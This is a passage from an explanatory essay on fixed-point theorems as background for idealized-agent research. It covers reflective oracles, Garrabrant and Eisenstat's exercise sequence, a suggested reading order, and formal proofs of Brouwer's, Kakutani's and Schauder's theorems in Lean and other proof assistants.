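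Another mistake is to expect a recipe. The proof of the diagonal lemma writes out the sentence it promises, but Brouwer's theorem does not supply any prices. Consider a trader who orders t shares of one sentence at every price, where t is a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The price map is

f(x) = max(0, min(1, x + t)).

The only fixed point is 0 if t is negative and 1 if t is positive, and every price is a fixed point if t = 0. As in Eisenstat's argument about the converse Lawvere problem, no rule for choosing a fixed point can vary continuously with t, so approximations of t may never be enough to find one. The market maker avoids this problem by allowing the trader a gain of up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. An order for t shares can gain at most |t| dollars at any price, so every price is acceptable when |t| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

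A third mistake is to treat a reflective oracle as a halting oracle. Let K be a program that runs another program X and outputs 1 if X halts. When asked whether K outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 if X halts, but may answer either 0 or 1 if X never halts. An answer of 0 therefore shows that X never halts, but an answer of 1 doesn't settle whether X halts.

### Garrabrant and Eisenstat's exercises

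*Fixed Points* is a 2018 online sequence by Garrabrant with about 30 exercises, which Sam Eisenstat helped develop. The exercises are grouped into topological, diagonal and iterative theorems, and are followed by a discussion and examples of research. Garrabrant acknowledges that they have no direct connection to AI safety, but advises people who want to study idealized agents to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. Garrabrant thinks this takes little more than a first course in each subject.

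The topological set has 13 exercises. The first is Sperner's lemma in one dimension. Each vertex of a path is coloured blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The exercise is to show that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours.

If we count the blue ends of each edge and add up the results, the total is odd, because the leftmost vertex belongs to one edge and every other blue vertex belongs to two. An edge contributes 1 to the total if its ends have different colours and 0 or 2 if they have the same colour, so the number of two-coloured edges must also be odd. For example, if the colours are blue, green, green, blue, green, the four edges have 1, 0, 1 and 1 blue ends, and three of them have two colours.

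From left to right along the path, the changes of colour alternate, so there is exactly one more change from blue to green than from green to blue. Similarly, in the plane, the number of three-coloured triangles whose colours run clockwise differs by exactly one from the number whose colours run anticlockwise.

The next two exercises use the lemma to prove the intermediate value theorem and Brouwer's theorem on an interval. Let f(x) = 1 − x², and colour x blue if f(x) ≥ x and green otherwise. If we divide [0, 1] into tenths, the two-coloured edge runs from 0.6 to 0.7. With hundredths it runs from 0.61 to 0.62, and with thousandths from 0.618 to 0.619. These endpoints are rational, but they converge to the fixed point (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer’s fixed point theorem and Sperner’s lemma* (Minagawa, 2025) shows that Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem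 are not equivalent even in one dimension. The lemma holds for the rational numbers, while the theorem needs completeness, the property that the real line has no gaps.

Later exercises extend both theorems to the plane and then to any finite dimension. In the last three, the reader proves Kakutani's theorem by finding continuous functions whose graphs come arbitrarily close to the graph of the correspondence. The exercises don't cover the infinite-dimensional extension that reflective oracles and Christiano's logic require.

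### An order of study

The following order postpones each topic until a proof needs it.

1. Stephen Abbott's *Understanding Analysis* covers sequences, compactness and continuity on the real line.
2. The first seven topological exercises prove Brouwer's theorem in the plane, and the notes by Shapiro can help with the harder ones. The ninth and tenth extend the proof to any finite dimension, which is all that the Fixed Point Lemma of Garrabrant and colleagues requires.
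3. Kim Border's *Fixed Point Theorems with Applications to Economics and Game Theory* covers correspondences and Kakutani's theorem. Nash's one-page proof is a good first application.
4. The chapters on product spaces and compactness in James Munkres's *Topology* prepare the reader for Glicksberg, and then for reflective oracles and Christiano's logic.

The missing analysis amounts to about one undergraduate project. Smetak's bachelor's thesis covers Brouwer's, Schauder's and Kakutani's theorems and an application to game theory in about 65 pages.

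### Using the theorems without proving them

There is a good argument for learning the definitions but skipping the proofs. Nash cited Kakutani's theorem and only checked its conditions, and the existence proof for reflective oracles uses the infinite-dimensional version in the same way. Being able to check the conditions is enough to follow the papers, explain their results, and prove that a new construction has a fixed point if it meets the conditions of a known theorem. But someone who doesn't know what a closed graph or the product topology is cannot check the conditions. The wrong citation in the 2013 draft was harmless only because a suitable theorem existed.

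The proofs matter more for anyone who wants to weaken a condition or show more than that a fixed point exists. For example, Shioji and Tanaka had to change the usual proof of Brouwer's theorem to show that weak König's lemma is enough to prove it. To find out whether a program can compute a fixed point, we have to know which steps of the proof a program can carry out.

### Computer-checked proofs

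Computers have checked the proofs, so nobody needs to learn them just to be sure that the theorems are true. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The file history of Isabelle's *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* shows that John Harrison proved the theorem in the proof assistant HOL Light and that Robert Himmelmann translated the proof for Isabelle, another assistant. lean-eval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* also lists a version in Coq.

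Progress was slower in Lean. Brendan Seamas Murphy proved Brouwer's theorem in Lean 3 with homology, an algebraic method for detecting holes in a space. When metakuntyyy asked in 2024 about moving the proof to Lean 4, Murphy explained that it already did not match Lean's main library, Mathlib, when it was finished. Others recommended rewriting it because Mathlib's treatment of homology had changed so much.

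Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, avoid homology. Their 4,768 lines of Lean 4 begin with a theorem by Herbert Scarf about finite sets with several orderings. Its proof works by counting rooms and doors, much like the proof of Sperner's lemma, and involves no analysis. Lyu and Li then apply the theorem to finer and finer grids in a simplex. In a triangle whose grid points have coordinates in thousandths, any two points of a room differ by less than 0.008 in each coordinate. They use compactness and continuity only in the next part, where they take the limit.

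Nash's theorem needs one more step, because a profile of mixed strategies is a point in a product of simplices. For two players who choose their first options with probabilities p and q, Lyu and Li combine the strategies into one point,

(p/2, (1 − p)/2, q/2, (1 − q)/2),

whose coordinates sum to 1. To recover the strategies, they divide each pair of coordinates by its sum. This is impossible at a point such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so they first move such points towards the centre of the larger simplex. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive that AI maintains, also includes a proof of Nash's theorem from Brouwer's.

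lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* credits ByteDance's AI system Seed Prover with automatic proofs of the theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani, Schauder and Nash. But in spring 2026, Mathlib contained part of Sperner's lemma, and a proof of Brouwer's theorem was still under review, according to lean-eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*. Mathlib also lacked Kakutani's theorem, according to Lean's problem page for it.

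The diagonal side also has computer-checked proofs. Reservoir's *Foundation*, a Lean 4 library, includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes games between programs that read each other's code, and cites an earlier project by Berns that formalized the agents of Barasz and colleagues.

The formal version of Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so it does not directly give a reflective oracle. We can instead use Schauder's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Banach space to itself has a fixed point. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length and no missing limits. Four AI provers proved the theorem in Lean between May 26 and June 1, 2026. Dividing the i-th coordinate of each point of [0, 1]^ℕ by 2ⁱ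 gives a compact convex subset of a Banach space. Schauder's theorem therefore gives the smoothed oracles described earlier, and a limit of these is an exactly reflective oracle.
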